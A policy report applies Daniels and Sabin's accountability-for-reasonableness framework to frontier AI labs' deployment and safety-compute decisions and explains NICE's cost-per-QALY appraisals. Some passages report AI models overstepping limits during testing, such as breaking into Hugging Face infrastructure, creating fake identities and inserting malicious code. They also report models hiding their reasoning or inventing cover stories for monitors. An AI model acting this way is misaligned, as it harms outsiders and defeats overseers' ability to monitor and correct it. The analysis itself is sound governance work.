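# Accountability for reasonableness as a standard for frontier AI labs' deployment and safety-resource decisions

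## What is accountability for reasonableness, and what problem was it made to solve?

Accountability for reasonableness is an account of how an organisation that shares out scarce resources can turn some people down and still give them reason to accept the decision. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist who directed the ethics programme of a non-profit health insurer, developed it in the 1990s with American insurers in mind. It applies to limit-setting, also called rationing or priority setting, which means deciding which claims on a scarce resource will go unmet. It sets four conditions on how an organisation decides: the reasons must be public, they must be relevant, people must have a way to appeal, and some form of regulation must enforce the other three conditions. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, ranks it among the most important standards in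 the debate over justice in health care.

In the early 1990s, a doctor might propose treating a patient's breast cancer with high-dose chemotherapy followed by a transplant of the patient's own bone marrow, a costly treatment whose benefits specialists disputed. The patient's health plan might class it as experimental and refuse to pay. Daniels and Sabin (1998) examined decisions about this treatment in *Last Chance Therapies and Managed Care*. "Last chance" means that the patient has no other medical option. Fleck, in *Last Chance Therapies*, describes the typical case as a very high price for a small chance of a small gain in life expectancy. Refusing could also be expensive. When one plan declined to cover the transplant, the patient's family sued, and in 1993 the jury in Fox v. HealthNet awarded them $89 million.

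A health plan that refuses to cover a treatment can tell the patient that the money will do more good elsewhere, but in the 1990s it could rarely say where. Daniels observed in *Distributive Justice and the Use of Summary Measures of Population Health Status* that managed care organisations (insurers that hold down costs by controlling which care their members get) compared a new technology only with the existing treatment for the same patients. One example was clopidogrel, a blood-thinning drug about 8 percent better than aspirin at preventing infarcts, such as heart attacks, in people at high risk, but far more expensive. A plan that refused to cover it was assuming that the money had a better use, without identifying one. The savings might pay for other members' care or for something unrelated to medicine, so the patient could not tell who or what would benefit from the refusal.

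### Disputes that no agreed principle settles

Even with the missing comparison filled in, a plan that makes its new treatments compete for one budget would still have to weigh one person's benefit against another's. One way to do this is cost-effectiveness analysis, which ranks treatments by the health they produce per dollar. Health is usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent. This method counts a QALY the same whoever receives it, and Daniels thought few people accept the consequences of doing so.

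One dispute concerns priority for the worst off. Suppose a plan can afford either treatment A or treatment B. The patients who need A start out much sicker, but B would produce more health in total. Someone who only wants to maximise total health picks B, while someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off picks A, however little good it does. When Daniels and others put such cases to students and health professionals, only a very small minority took each extreme. The rest fell in between and varied a good deal in how much total benefit they would give up to help the sicker group.

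A second dispute is about whether small benefits to many people can outweigh large benefits to a few. In 1990 the state of Oregon published a list of treatments, ranked by costs and benefits, that put capping a tooth above removing an appendix. An appendectomy cost about $4,000, which would pay for many caps, and the small benefits of those caps added up to more than the benefit of one life-saving operation. Any method that adds up benefits without restriction will let some amount of dental work outweigh a life. Some critics blamed crude numbers, but better numbers might have changed this ranking without solving that underlying problem. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose work Daniels discusses, proposed a restriction under which some goods are too minor to count at all against a life. Saving enough arms could perhaps still outweigh saving one life, since nobody has to give up an arm to save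 a stranger. Daniels found this helpful but well short of what a real budget committee would need.

The evidence that such disagreements are deep is rather informal. It comes largely from classroom polls, along with Norwegian surveys in which answers varied with political party and with the number the interviewer started from. But the argument does not need much more evidence, because Daniels claimed only that nobody has solved the problems yet and that no publicly acceptable solution is in prospect. People's answers probably depend on their wider moral outlooks, which further discussion of hospital budgets is unlikely to change.

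A more general theory of justice doesn't help either. Daniels's own theory held that health matters because it protects the range of life plans open to a person, and that a just society protects fair opportunity. But as Badano (2017) explains in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, the theory can't settle the dispute over the worst off, or the one over teeth and appendixes, because a wide range of answers looks equally just by the standard of fair opportunity. Governments had the same difficulty in practice. Several countries set up national commissions to state principles for setting priorities, but according to a critique that Daniels (2000) endorsed in *Accountability for reasonableness*, the principles were too general and unclear to use.

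### Legitimacy, fairness and the turn to procedure

Daniels and Sabin separated two questions in the patient's "why should I accept this?" The first is about legitimacy, and asks what gives a health plan, which nobody elected, the standing to make such a decision. The second is about fairness, and asks when a person who loses has good reason to regard the limit as fair, even if somebody must decide. Someone can have the standing to decide and still decide unfairly, as when a health minister steers transplants to friends. Someone can also reach a fair decision without the standing to impose it, as when a professor draws up a fair list of transplant priorities. Daniels and Sabin wanted one process to answer both questions. According to Daniels, the legitimacy of limits depends on how an organisation sets them and not just on who holds the authority.

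In a pluralist society, people who argue carefully and in good faith still disagree about principles, so a health plan cannot defend a refusal just by showing that it applied agreed principles correctly. But people may still agree on a fair way to decide. The central idea of *Setting Limits Fairly*, Daniels and Sabin's book on the framework, is that without consensus on principles for allocating medical resources, we should rely on a fair process. Badano traces this idea to John Rawls's notion of pure procedural justice, which applies when there is no independent test of the right outcome, so that whatever a fair procedure yields is fair, like the winnings from a series of honest bets. In a passage quoted in Nunes and Rego's *Priority Setting in Health Care* (2013), Daniels concludes that our "rights are not violated" when a fair procedure favours the needs of others over our own.

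But the comparison with honest bets is loose. Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, found Daniels "remarkably unclear" about the sense in which the process makes its outcomes fair, and concluded that "constrained pure procedural justice" describes it best. That seems right, because Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, an update of the earlier article, wrote that more general requirements of justice, such as a ban on discrimination, restrict what even a fair process may decide. So the process fills a gap within a theory of justice.

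Daniels argued that knowing what most people want, whether from a vote or a survey, is not enough to settle a moral disagreement. If a group can buy only one flavour of ice cream, a vote between vanilla and chocolate is a sensible way to please as many people as possible, and the losers are only slightly disappointed. But the belief that it is wrong to abandon the sickest patients is more than a matter of taste. A majority can be mistaken about what is right, and it can act on reasons that the minority considers irrelevant. Daniels thought a vote may still settle the matter if people deliberate using only reasons that everyone can recognise as the right kind, and they still disagree. The losers then know that they lost to a kind of argument they accept, even if they would have weighed it differently, and not merely to greater numbers.

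### The four conditions

In the fuller of Daniels and Sabin's wordings, which Heinrichs reproduces, the conditions come to this:

1. Publicity condition: the organisation must make its decisions to limit care, direct or indirect, publicly accessible together with its reasons for them.
2. Relevance condition: the reasons must amount to a reasonable explanation of how the organisation seeks "value for money" in meeting the varied needs of a particular population from limited resources. An explanation is reasonable if it appeals to evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those disposed to seek terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another.
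3. Appeals condition: people must have ways to challenge a decision and get the dispute resolved, and the organisation must have ways to revise its policies when new evidence or arguments turn up.
4. Enforcement condition: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the organisation meets the other three. Daniels and Sabin also call this the regulative condition.

Publicity matters morally because people should not have to accept decisions that affect their well-being without knowing the grounds. As Daniels wrote, "there must be no secrets where justice is involved". Publicity also has a cumulative effect, which Daniels compared to case law. Suppose a plan declines a cancer drug on the stated ground that a few extra weeks of life do not justify the price. A year later it approves a heart drug that offers much the same gain at much the same price. Anyone who went without the cancer drug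 can now compare the two rationales and ask what the difference is. The plan has to name one or reconsider one of the decisions. The condition does not make earlier decisions binding in the way a higher court's rulings bind a lower court. But it publicly commits the plan to its reasons, and outsiders can use the record to judge whether the plan is consistent over time.

Because such a record grows over time, the framework can also start without agreed principles. In the debate over rationing, some people wanted explicit rules set in advance, and others preferred to leave decisions to quiet professional judgement. Daniels placed accountability for reasonableness between these positions. It requires openness about the reasoning in each case, and usable standards may emerge as cases accumulate. Daniels called this social learning and thought it the best prospect for eventual agreement. He hoped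 publication would have this effect over many years, but that depends on organisations publishing reasons specific enough to compare.

The relevance condition rests on a shared goal. Daniels argued that people join a health plan so that it will meet their different needs out of limited funds, and that a reason is relevant only if it bears on doing that fairly. Evidence that a drug adds little to survival is therefore relevant, but a manager's friendship with the maker of a rival drug is not. An appeal to religious faith is also excluded, because members who do not share the faith cannot be expected to cooperate on that basis. Agreeing on which reasons are relevant requires much less than agreeing on the result. Two members may both accept that severity of illness and total benefit matter, yet disagree about which should prevail. The member who loses may still think the decision is wrong,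 but cannot complain that it is unreasonable.

Critics dispute whether people could agree even on which reasons are relevant, and the answer may depend on who has to agree. In the shorter wording that Daniels gave for managed care organisations, "all parties" (managers, clinicians, patients and consumers in general) must be able to accept the reasons as relevant. An organisation could check this, at least roughly, by asking its members. The fuller wording refers instead to fair-minded people, so the organisation would also have to judge which members are being fair-minded.

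Appeals help people whom a general rule fits badly, and they bring in facts and arguments that the decision-makers missed. Singer and colleagues studied two committees, one for cardiac care and one for cancer. Daniels noted that revision led these committees to better decisions by making them more sensitive to differences between patients, but he thought that the people affected should have their own mechanism for appeal. Enforcement is the least developed of the four conditions. Daniels gave it a single sentence and did not specify who regulates, with what powers, or whether an organisation may regulate itself.

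In *Managed Care and Health Care Reform*, Sabin gives an example of what enforcement might look like. Geller and colleagues had studied a public mental health programme that sent patients to a selected network of hospitals. The rationale was understandable: to use more private hospitals without letting public spending rise sharply. The researchers found that younger white women with a personality disorder and a history of substance abuse did badly, and proposed that the public purchaser write improvements into its contracts. The example includes a stated reason, a check against evidence and a contract with consequences, and it required no new regulator. But this worked because the purchaser was a public body with bargaining power, which a single patient facing a private insurer does not have.

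### From private insurers to public agencies

American private health insurance shaped the framework. Daniels and Sabin's founding paper, *Limits to Health Care* (1997), names "the legitimacy problem for insurers" in its subtitle. By Sabin's account, states and employers pressed for relief from health costs in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and car makers discovered that they spent more on employees' health care than on steel. After President Clinton's reform plan collapsed, a lightly regulated, largely for-profit managed care industry took over containing costs, while politicians and purchasers falsely maintained that the market could supply all necessary care without rationing. Sabin called the result "rationing in drag". In a national survey he cites, 61 percent of people in heavily managed plans worried that their plan would put saving money ahead of giving them the best treatment, compared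 with 34 percent in traditional plans.

Daniels regarded the for-profit health plan as the hardest case for the theory, because its owners can gain when it refuses coverage and its members often cannot switch to another plan. He meant the four conditions to connect the company's decisions to a democratic body by letting everyone examine and debate its private answers to an unsolved public problem, though the conditions do not make the company itself democratic.

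Public bodies adopted accountability for reasonableness more readily than the insurers for whom Daniels and Sabin first wrote. By 2008, Daniels and Sabin could list the health systems of Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden as explicitly applying the framework, along with two American organisations, Kaiser Permanente and the Veterans Administration. The best-known example became Britain's NICE, which advises on the treatments that the health service in England should fund. A public agency starts with a better claim to authority than a private insurer because a government has given it the task, but it faces the same disagreements over how much priority to give the worst off and how to weigh small benefits to many people. Daniels had pointed out early on that these disagreements would arise just as much in sharing out legal aid, special education or income support.

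Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* later applied the framework to AI, as a way to choose between rival definitions of fairness for an algorithm. Neither Wong nor Daniels and Sabin applied it to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. This report does so for two decisions: when a lab may deploy a model, and how much of its computing power should go to safety.

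## Are a frontier lab's choices enough like health care rationing?

### The two decisions and who makes them

Once a frontier lab has trained a model, it has to decide whether to keep it for its own staff, offer it to selected customers, or release it to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described an Anthropic model that staff used heavily for coding and for generating data, but that the company had no plans to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned a broad release, but at first only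 trusted testers would get the strongest of these abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

Labs make these choices partly by setting deployment thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which a lab must add safeguards, seek further review or withhold a model, even from its own staff.

The other decision is how to divide computing power, or compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that labs regularly publish how much compute goes to serving customers, to classifiers that detect misuse, to research that makes models more capable, and to other research, and how much sits idle. Safety compute is compute used for safety research, safety testing or monitoring, though people differ on what counts. For example, Dean and Larsen would count research that makes a model both safer and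 more capable as capability research. The sums involved are large. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

At OpenAI, senior executives have the final say on deployment. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Anthropic (2023) set out its rules in a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised many times. The 2026 rewrite includes a safeguard for cases where the argument for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI,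 Anthropic in such cases needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission.

These arrangements all concern deployment. Dividing up compute looks more like ordinary budgeting, which senior management presumably settles. The public doesn't elect the people who make either kind of decision, so Daniels and Sabin's question about what gives health plans the right to decide also applies to labs.

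### Wong's argument for algorithms

Wong came to accountability for reasonableness through a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the software rated Black defendants as medium or high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, answered that people with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate whatever their race. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, and researchers proved that no algorithm can satisfy both except in unrealistic cases, such as when it predicts perfectly. Making the software fairer can also make it less accurate, which some people will see as a loss of public safety.

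Wong argued that better engineering could not settle this, because each definition favours somebody. Judges want scores that predict reoffending well, while defendants from a minority group want no greater chance than anyone else of being wrongly rated high-risk. Wong therefore treated the choice as political and drew three parallels with health care. First, people in a liberal democracy reasonably disagree about what is fair. Second, no decision can satisfy all their claims, in medicine because resources are finite and in algorithms because the definitions are mathematically incompatible. Third, the decision-maker is often a private organisation, which answers directly to its shareholders and only indirectly to everyone else.

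Wong then reworded the four conditions for algorithms. Under the publicity condition, a company must publish the definition of fairness it chose and its reasons. Wong added that it must explain in non-technical language what the algorithm will do and to which groups, and that using the algorithm without such an explanation is illegitimate. Under the relevance condition, the company must explain why its priorities are the best way to make progress towards fairness. Wong suggested that companies test their reasons by involving a broad range of the people affected. He favoured Badano's stricter test, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept, and so choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. Wong hardly changed the appeals condition, but thought it more pressing for a technology still in its early days. His enforcement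 condition requires public regulation, whereas Daniels and Sabin's fuller wording also allowed voluntary regulation.

Two further ideas in Wong's paper are relevant to frontier labs. First, some moral philosophers hold that imposing a significant risk on people without their consent is wrong unless something justifies it. Wong offered this view only as an example, and noted that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson had questioned whether consent makes sense outside dealings with individuals. The second idea is the all-affected principle, that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or indirectly.

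Whether the argument extends from algorithmic fairness to frontier labs depends on two questions that Wong left open: whether non-citizens should have a voice, and whether national security is open to public deliberation at all. These questions matter a great deal for a model that can break into well-protected computers anywhere, though they may not matter much for software that scores loan applications in one country.

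### Where the likeness holds

Compute is the easier case. A chip serving customers cannot run a safety experiment at the same time, so each use has an opportunity cost, the benefit lost by not using the chip for something else. Spending from a health budget has the same kind of opportunity cost. Labs could even do better than the health plans of the 1990s, which could rarely tell a patient where the money the plan saved would go. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic considers compute among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. A lab that turned down a safety team's request could therefore name the project that got the chips instead.

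Even here, the comparison is awkward because the claimants in health care are the patients who need treatment, while those in a lab are research and product teams. The people with the most at stake in the safety team's request work outside the lab and have probably never heard of the request.

Deployment doesn't involve scarcity in the same way. One customer's use of a model doesn't use it up, so a lab that withholds a model is not saving it for someone who needs it more. But people's claims still conflict, because some would gain from using the model, others (sometimes the same people) would face the risks, and no decision can give everyone access while sparing everyone the danger. This conflict is closer to Wong's problem than to Daniels and Sabin's because it doesn't come from a limited budget.

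Withholding a model also denies people something, so a lab sets limits whichever way it decides. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits". He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalled a father who died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Anyone who shares even part of that expectation has to weigh the deaths that faster progress could have prevented. Withholding a model can also leave people less well defended, because a model that finds security flaws can help system owners repair them.

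People who lose out when a lab delays a model are much harder to identify than patients who are denied care by a health plan. A patient whose plan refuses a transplant knows about it and can object, but nobody can know that an unreleased model would have led to a cure for their illness. The people whom a released model will harm are just as hard to identify in advance. A lab that waited for those harmed by its decisions to object would therefore hear from almost none of them.

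The framework is also meant for disagreements that persist among well-informed people, which a lab can't settle by asking experts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, found deep disagreement inside both labs. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

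The sources are anonymous, and Mills gave no count of how many people held each view. It is also unclear how much of this disagreement is the kind Daniels and Sabin had in mind. Whether researchers can find a way to control a very capable model is a factual question that better experiments might answer, but experiments are unlikely to settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for how much medical progress. Two employees could agree on the odds that a model will escape control and still disagree about whether to release it. Health plans faced a similar mix of questions over bone marrow transplants.

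Well-informed people outside the companies also disagree. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz accepted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considered even the standards Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate" in a race to superintelligence. The companies have also acted differently. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, while Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. This contrast is weaker evidence of disagreement than a split among colleagues, because the two companies were judging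 different models.

Wong's third parallel, private decisions with public effects, holds more clearly for frontier labs than it did for COMPAS. Outsiders have already borne some of the effects, even when no model had been released. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders therefore have reason to ask about a decision to keep a model in-house, particularly since the company keeps most of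 the immediate benefit.

### Where the likeness strains

A lab profits from its own decisions, as did the for-profit health plans that Daniels regarded as the hardest case for the theory. But a health plan gains by refusing a treatment, whereas a lab usually gains by releasing a model and earns nothing directly from most safety research. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Amodei replied, in effect, that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

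The profit motive doesn't rule out the comparison, but it affects the conditions on appeals and enforcement. Appeals in health care mainly protect patients whom a plan has refused, but at a lab people would also need a way to challenge an approval. Voluntary enforcement is hard to trust if the company stands to gain from approving, which is a reason to prefer Wong's wording of the enforcement condition.

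Labs and health plans also differ only in degree in how uncertain their probabilities are. The health plan that weighed clopidogrel against aspirin could at least start from a figure of 8 percent, while labs have much less to go on. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Testing may also become less informative as models improve. Mills's sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

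A fair process can cope with bad evidence if it is explicit about how bad the evidence is. A lab would have to publish its range of estimates and any serious dissent, and state in advance which way it will decide when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests how this might work. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in August 2026, it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach its highest threshold for cyber risk, but it had already slowed the release. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, it concluded that Astra did reach the threshold. Outsiders can examine and dispute a rule that treats an unanswered question as a reason for caution, even if they cannot check the probabilities.

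A lab's need for secrecy is harder to accommodate. A health plan can usually publish its reasons without putting anyone in danger. A lab that published exactly how its model defeats a security system, or how it guards the model against theft, would help attackers. Anthropic accordingly promises in its policy to publish key information about evaluations and deployment, but without sensitive details.

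The publicity condition can still be met despite this if the exception stays narrow. Most of what people need to judge a decision is harmless to publish, including the threshold, the level of risk the lab was prepared to accept, and the benefits it expected. The lab could state that it is withholding the rest and let independent reviewers see it. Somebody else has to be able to check what is withheld, because a company might label embarrassing information as hazardous. Anthropic's policy already allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report, the company's published assessment of the severe risks from its models and its case for proceeding. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers.

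A more serious difference is that a lab's choices can put people at risk who are not its customers. The relevance condition rests on the goal that members of a health plan share, and someone who has never used a chatbot shares no such goal with OpenAI. A lab that deploys a dangerous model may also expose strangers to harm, and many people think this needs a stronger justification than failing to help someone, which is what a health plan does when it refuses a member's treatment.

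Wong's all-affected principle could replace the shared goal as the basis for owing people reasons. Under this principle, a lab owes reasons to strangers because its decision affects them, whether or not they ever joined anything. The reasons must then be ones the public could accept, including people in other countries, and strong demand from customers is no longer a sufficient reason. This changes the relevance condition more than any other difference does. It also makes the condition harder to apply, because the public has no agreed purpose to test reasons against, as the members of a health plan do. If a lab could find no reason for a deployment that a bystander could accept, the framework would count against that deployment.

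Irreversible harm is a problem for the appeals condition. A patient who dies after a health plan refuses treatment gains nothing from a later change of policy. But the plan can treat later patients differently, and the gradual social learning that Daniels hoped for depends on having later cases. Some people at the labs fear harms that would leave no later cases. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct.

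An appeal after deployment is useless against a harm of that size, and so is a fine. People would have to be able to object before deployment, and for some models before internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic presented the delay as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but a similar pause could give objectors time to make their case. Even an early appeal might not be enough. A ceiling on the risk of killing everyone could work like the ban on discrimination, as a requirement of justice that no lab could set aside, however carefully it deliberated.

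Competition weakens the comparison most. A health plan's decision not to cover a drug holds for its own members whatever other plans do, but a lab's restraint is more vulnerable to what its rivals do. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude during a dispute with the company, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Lotz reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

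Each lab can also argue that if it holds back, a less careful rival will go ahead instead. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) named this fear, along with commercial pressure, as the reason companies keep building. The argument is relevant because it bears on how much difference one lab's restraint would make. But every lab can make it at once, and if they all act on it, the total risk rises even though each company has a defensible case. Publishing the reasons for decisions would help a little, because if a lab had justified a release by pointing to its rivals, others could see that this excuse no longer applied when the rivals held back.

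Amodei is more hopeful about competition. In the second essay he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices afterwards. Restraint might spread in the same way, though a practice that attracts staff is easier to copy than a delay that gives up a lead. If it doesn't spread, a lab could satisfy all four conditions and withhold a dangerous model for good reasons, yet the public could face much the same danger from another company a few months later. The lab's decision would still be fair, but it would protect people for long only if enforcement covered every lab near the frontier.

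## How does NICE decide which treatments to fund?

NICE's decisions apply across the whole health service in England, a reach that a single lab's restraint lacks. When NICE recommends a drug through technology appraisal, its main programme, regulations require the health service to fund it, normally within three months. NICE (2022) sets out the process in a public manual, which it last updated in March 2026.

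NICE also committed itself to Daniels and Sabin's framework by name, stating in 2008 that its procedures provided for accountability for reasonableness (Charlton, *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, 2021). It combined the framework with what Charlton calls an ethics of opportunity costs, under which money should go where it produces the most health unless a committee finds a weighty enough reason to depart from that. Daniels and Sabin left organisations to work out which reasons are relevant, and NICE used this principle to do so.

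### One drug's route through NICE

Suppose a company has developed a drug for a severe lung disease. NICE's prioritisation board decides whether to appraise it and which NICE programme should do so. NICE publishes the framework the board uses, which helps meet the publicity condition.

NICE also sets the scope, the exact question for the appraisal, including which patients it covers and which existing treatments to compare the drug with. According to NICE's *The scope*, this normally happens while the board is still selecting topics. Companies, patient groups and doctors' organisations can comment on a draft. The scope falls under the relevance condition because it determines what evidence will count.

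The company then has 56 days to submit its evidence, and its medical director must sign a statement that it has disclosed all the trial data the scope calls for. The submission normally includes an economic model, often a spreadsheet, that projects the treatment's costs and patients' outcomes. An independent academic group reviews the submission, questions the company, and can rerun the model with different assumptions. The company may correct factual errors in the group's report, but the group is responsible for the report's conclusions. The submission and the report both serve the relevance condition because they establish how far the evidence supports the company's claims.

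The critique used to be more independent. Until 2006, the academics carried out their own review of all the published research, as Charlton describes in *NICE and Fair?* (2019). In the single-drug appraisals that NICE introduced that year, they mainly review what the company has sent. The company's estimate will almost always favour its drug, so the academics have to show that it is wrong.

An independent committee then weighs the evidence, partly in public, with patients and clinicians attending as experts. It must judge whether the right comparison was made, how plausible the model's assumptions are, and what the consequences of a wrong decision would be. These judgements are the main test of relevance. NICE publishes the committee's papers on its website within seven days of sending them to the participating organisations, with confidential passages removed, which meets much of the publicity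 condition.

If the committee is inclined to refuse a treatment, the public learns of it before the decision is final. In September 2026, for example, NICE published draft guidance on lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that protects against HIV. As Bone reported in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (2026), NICE accepted that the injection reduces the risk of infection more than daily tablets do, but did not consider it a cost-effective use of NHS money. According to NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, people usually then comment on the committee's recommendation, and the committee may revise it. Consultation therefore covers the part of the appeals condition that concerns new evidence and arguments. NICE later publishes the comments, without names, along with its replies.

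NICE issues the committee's settled view as final draft guidance, which can be formally appealed. Once any appeal is over, NICE publishes the final guidance, the evidence behind it and an explanation for the general public, and the duty to fund takes effect. That duty gives NICE's recommendations their force, but the enforcement condition requires a way to hold NICE itself to the other three conditions. Regulations provide this by creating the right of appeal, and courts can quash guidance that NICE produced unfairly.

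### The price of an extra QALY

The figure at the centre of most appraisals is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER. It is the extra cost of the new treatment divided by the extra QALYs it produces, compared with what patients get now:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

Suppose the lung drug costs £40,000 more per patient than current treatment and adds 1.5 QALYs, for example three more years at half of full health. Its ICER is £40,000 ÷ 1.5, or about £26,700 per QALY.

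NICE can give QALYs more weight when a disease is severe. It measures severity by how much future health patients lose under current treatment. If people of the same age and sex as the lung patients can expect 15 more QALYs, but the patients can expect only 2, the patients lose 13 QALYs, or 87 percent of their future health. A loss of 12 to 18 QALYs, or of 85 to 95 percent, gets a weight of 1.2, and a larger loss gets 1.7. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight. The percentage measure allows older patients to qualify even if they would have expected fewer than 12 more QALYs without the disease.

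With the weight of 1.2, the drug's 1.5 QALYs count as 1.8, and the ICER falls to about £22,200. This weighting is NICE's practical answer to the dispute over priority for the worst off. Like most of the people Daniels polled, NICE takes a middle position, counting the sickest patients' gains for more, but at most 1.7 times as much.

NICE then compares the ICER with a range, which was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY from 2004 until early 2026 and is now £25,000 to £35,000. If the ICER is below the range, a committee normally recommends the drug, provided it trusts the estimate. If the ICER is within the range, the committee must give explicit reasons for recommending the drug, such as benefits that QALYs fail to capture or an effect on health inequalities. Above the range, the committee needs a stronger case as the ICER rises.

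In its manual, NICE also asks for the net health benefit, which is the drug's QALYs minus the QALYs that the money spent on it would produce elsewhere if a QALY there cost £25,000 or £35,000. The results for the lung drug are below.

| | Without severity weight | With weight of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra QALYs counted | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ICER | about £26,700 | about £22,200 |
| Position in the old range (£20,000–£30,000) | inside | inside |
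| Position in the current range (£25,000–£35,000) | inside | below |
| Net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Net health benefit at £35,000 per QALY | +0.36 | +0.66 |

Even with the severity weight, a committee using the old range would have had to explain why it was recommending this drug. The weighted figure falls below the current range, so a committee would now normally recommend it. The extra 0.3 QALYs in the right-hand column reflect a judgement about whose health matters more, not additional health, and NICE accepts in its manual that acting on that judgement may reduce the total health the health service produces.

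Committees don't decide by the range alone. In 2017 one rejected naltrexone–bupropion, a weight-loss tablet, although its estimated ICER of £23,750 was inside the range. Charlton recounts that the committee wanted more certainty than the evidence offered, because a very large number of people might take the tablet for a long time and a wrong estimate would be expensive. Someone who was refused the tablet could disagree with that reasoning but could hardly call it irrelevant.

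### How the range went up

NICE had never formally raised its range before. Charlton found no clear empirical or ethical rationale for the old range in NICE's published statements of principle.

NICE announced the new range on 1 December 2025. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported it under the headline "NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States". Eight days later the government opened a consultation on whether ministers should have the power to set the range. It also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a minister's direction. The consultation had three multiple-choice questions, none about whether the range should rise.

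The consultation drew 203 responses. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), 76 percent of respondents opposed removing NICE's duty to consult. Many also feared political interference, though some businesses wanted ministers to have wider powers. People chose whether to respond, so the results don't measure public opinion. The government went ahead with both changes, and the regulations came into force in March 2026.

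The Department argued that the range determines how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, which is a matter for an elected government. NICE agreed that government should decide the level of spending in a health service funded by taxes. This is a strong argument about legitimacy, because voters can remove ministers but not NICE's committee members, and economists cannot deduce from data how much a country should spend on new drugs. Ministers' power is also limited, because they can set the range but cannot tell a committee what to conclude about a particular drug.

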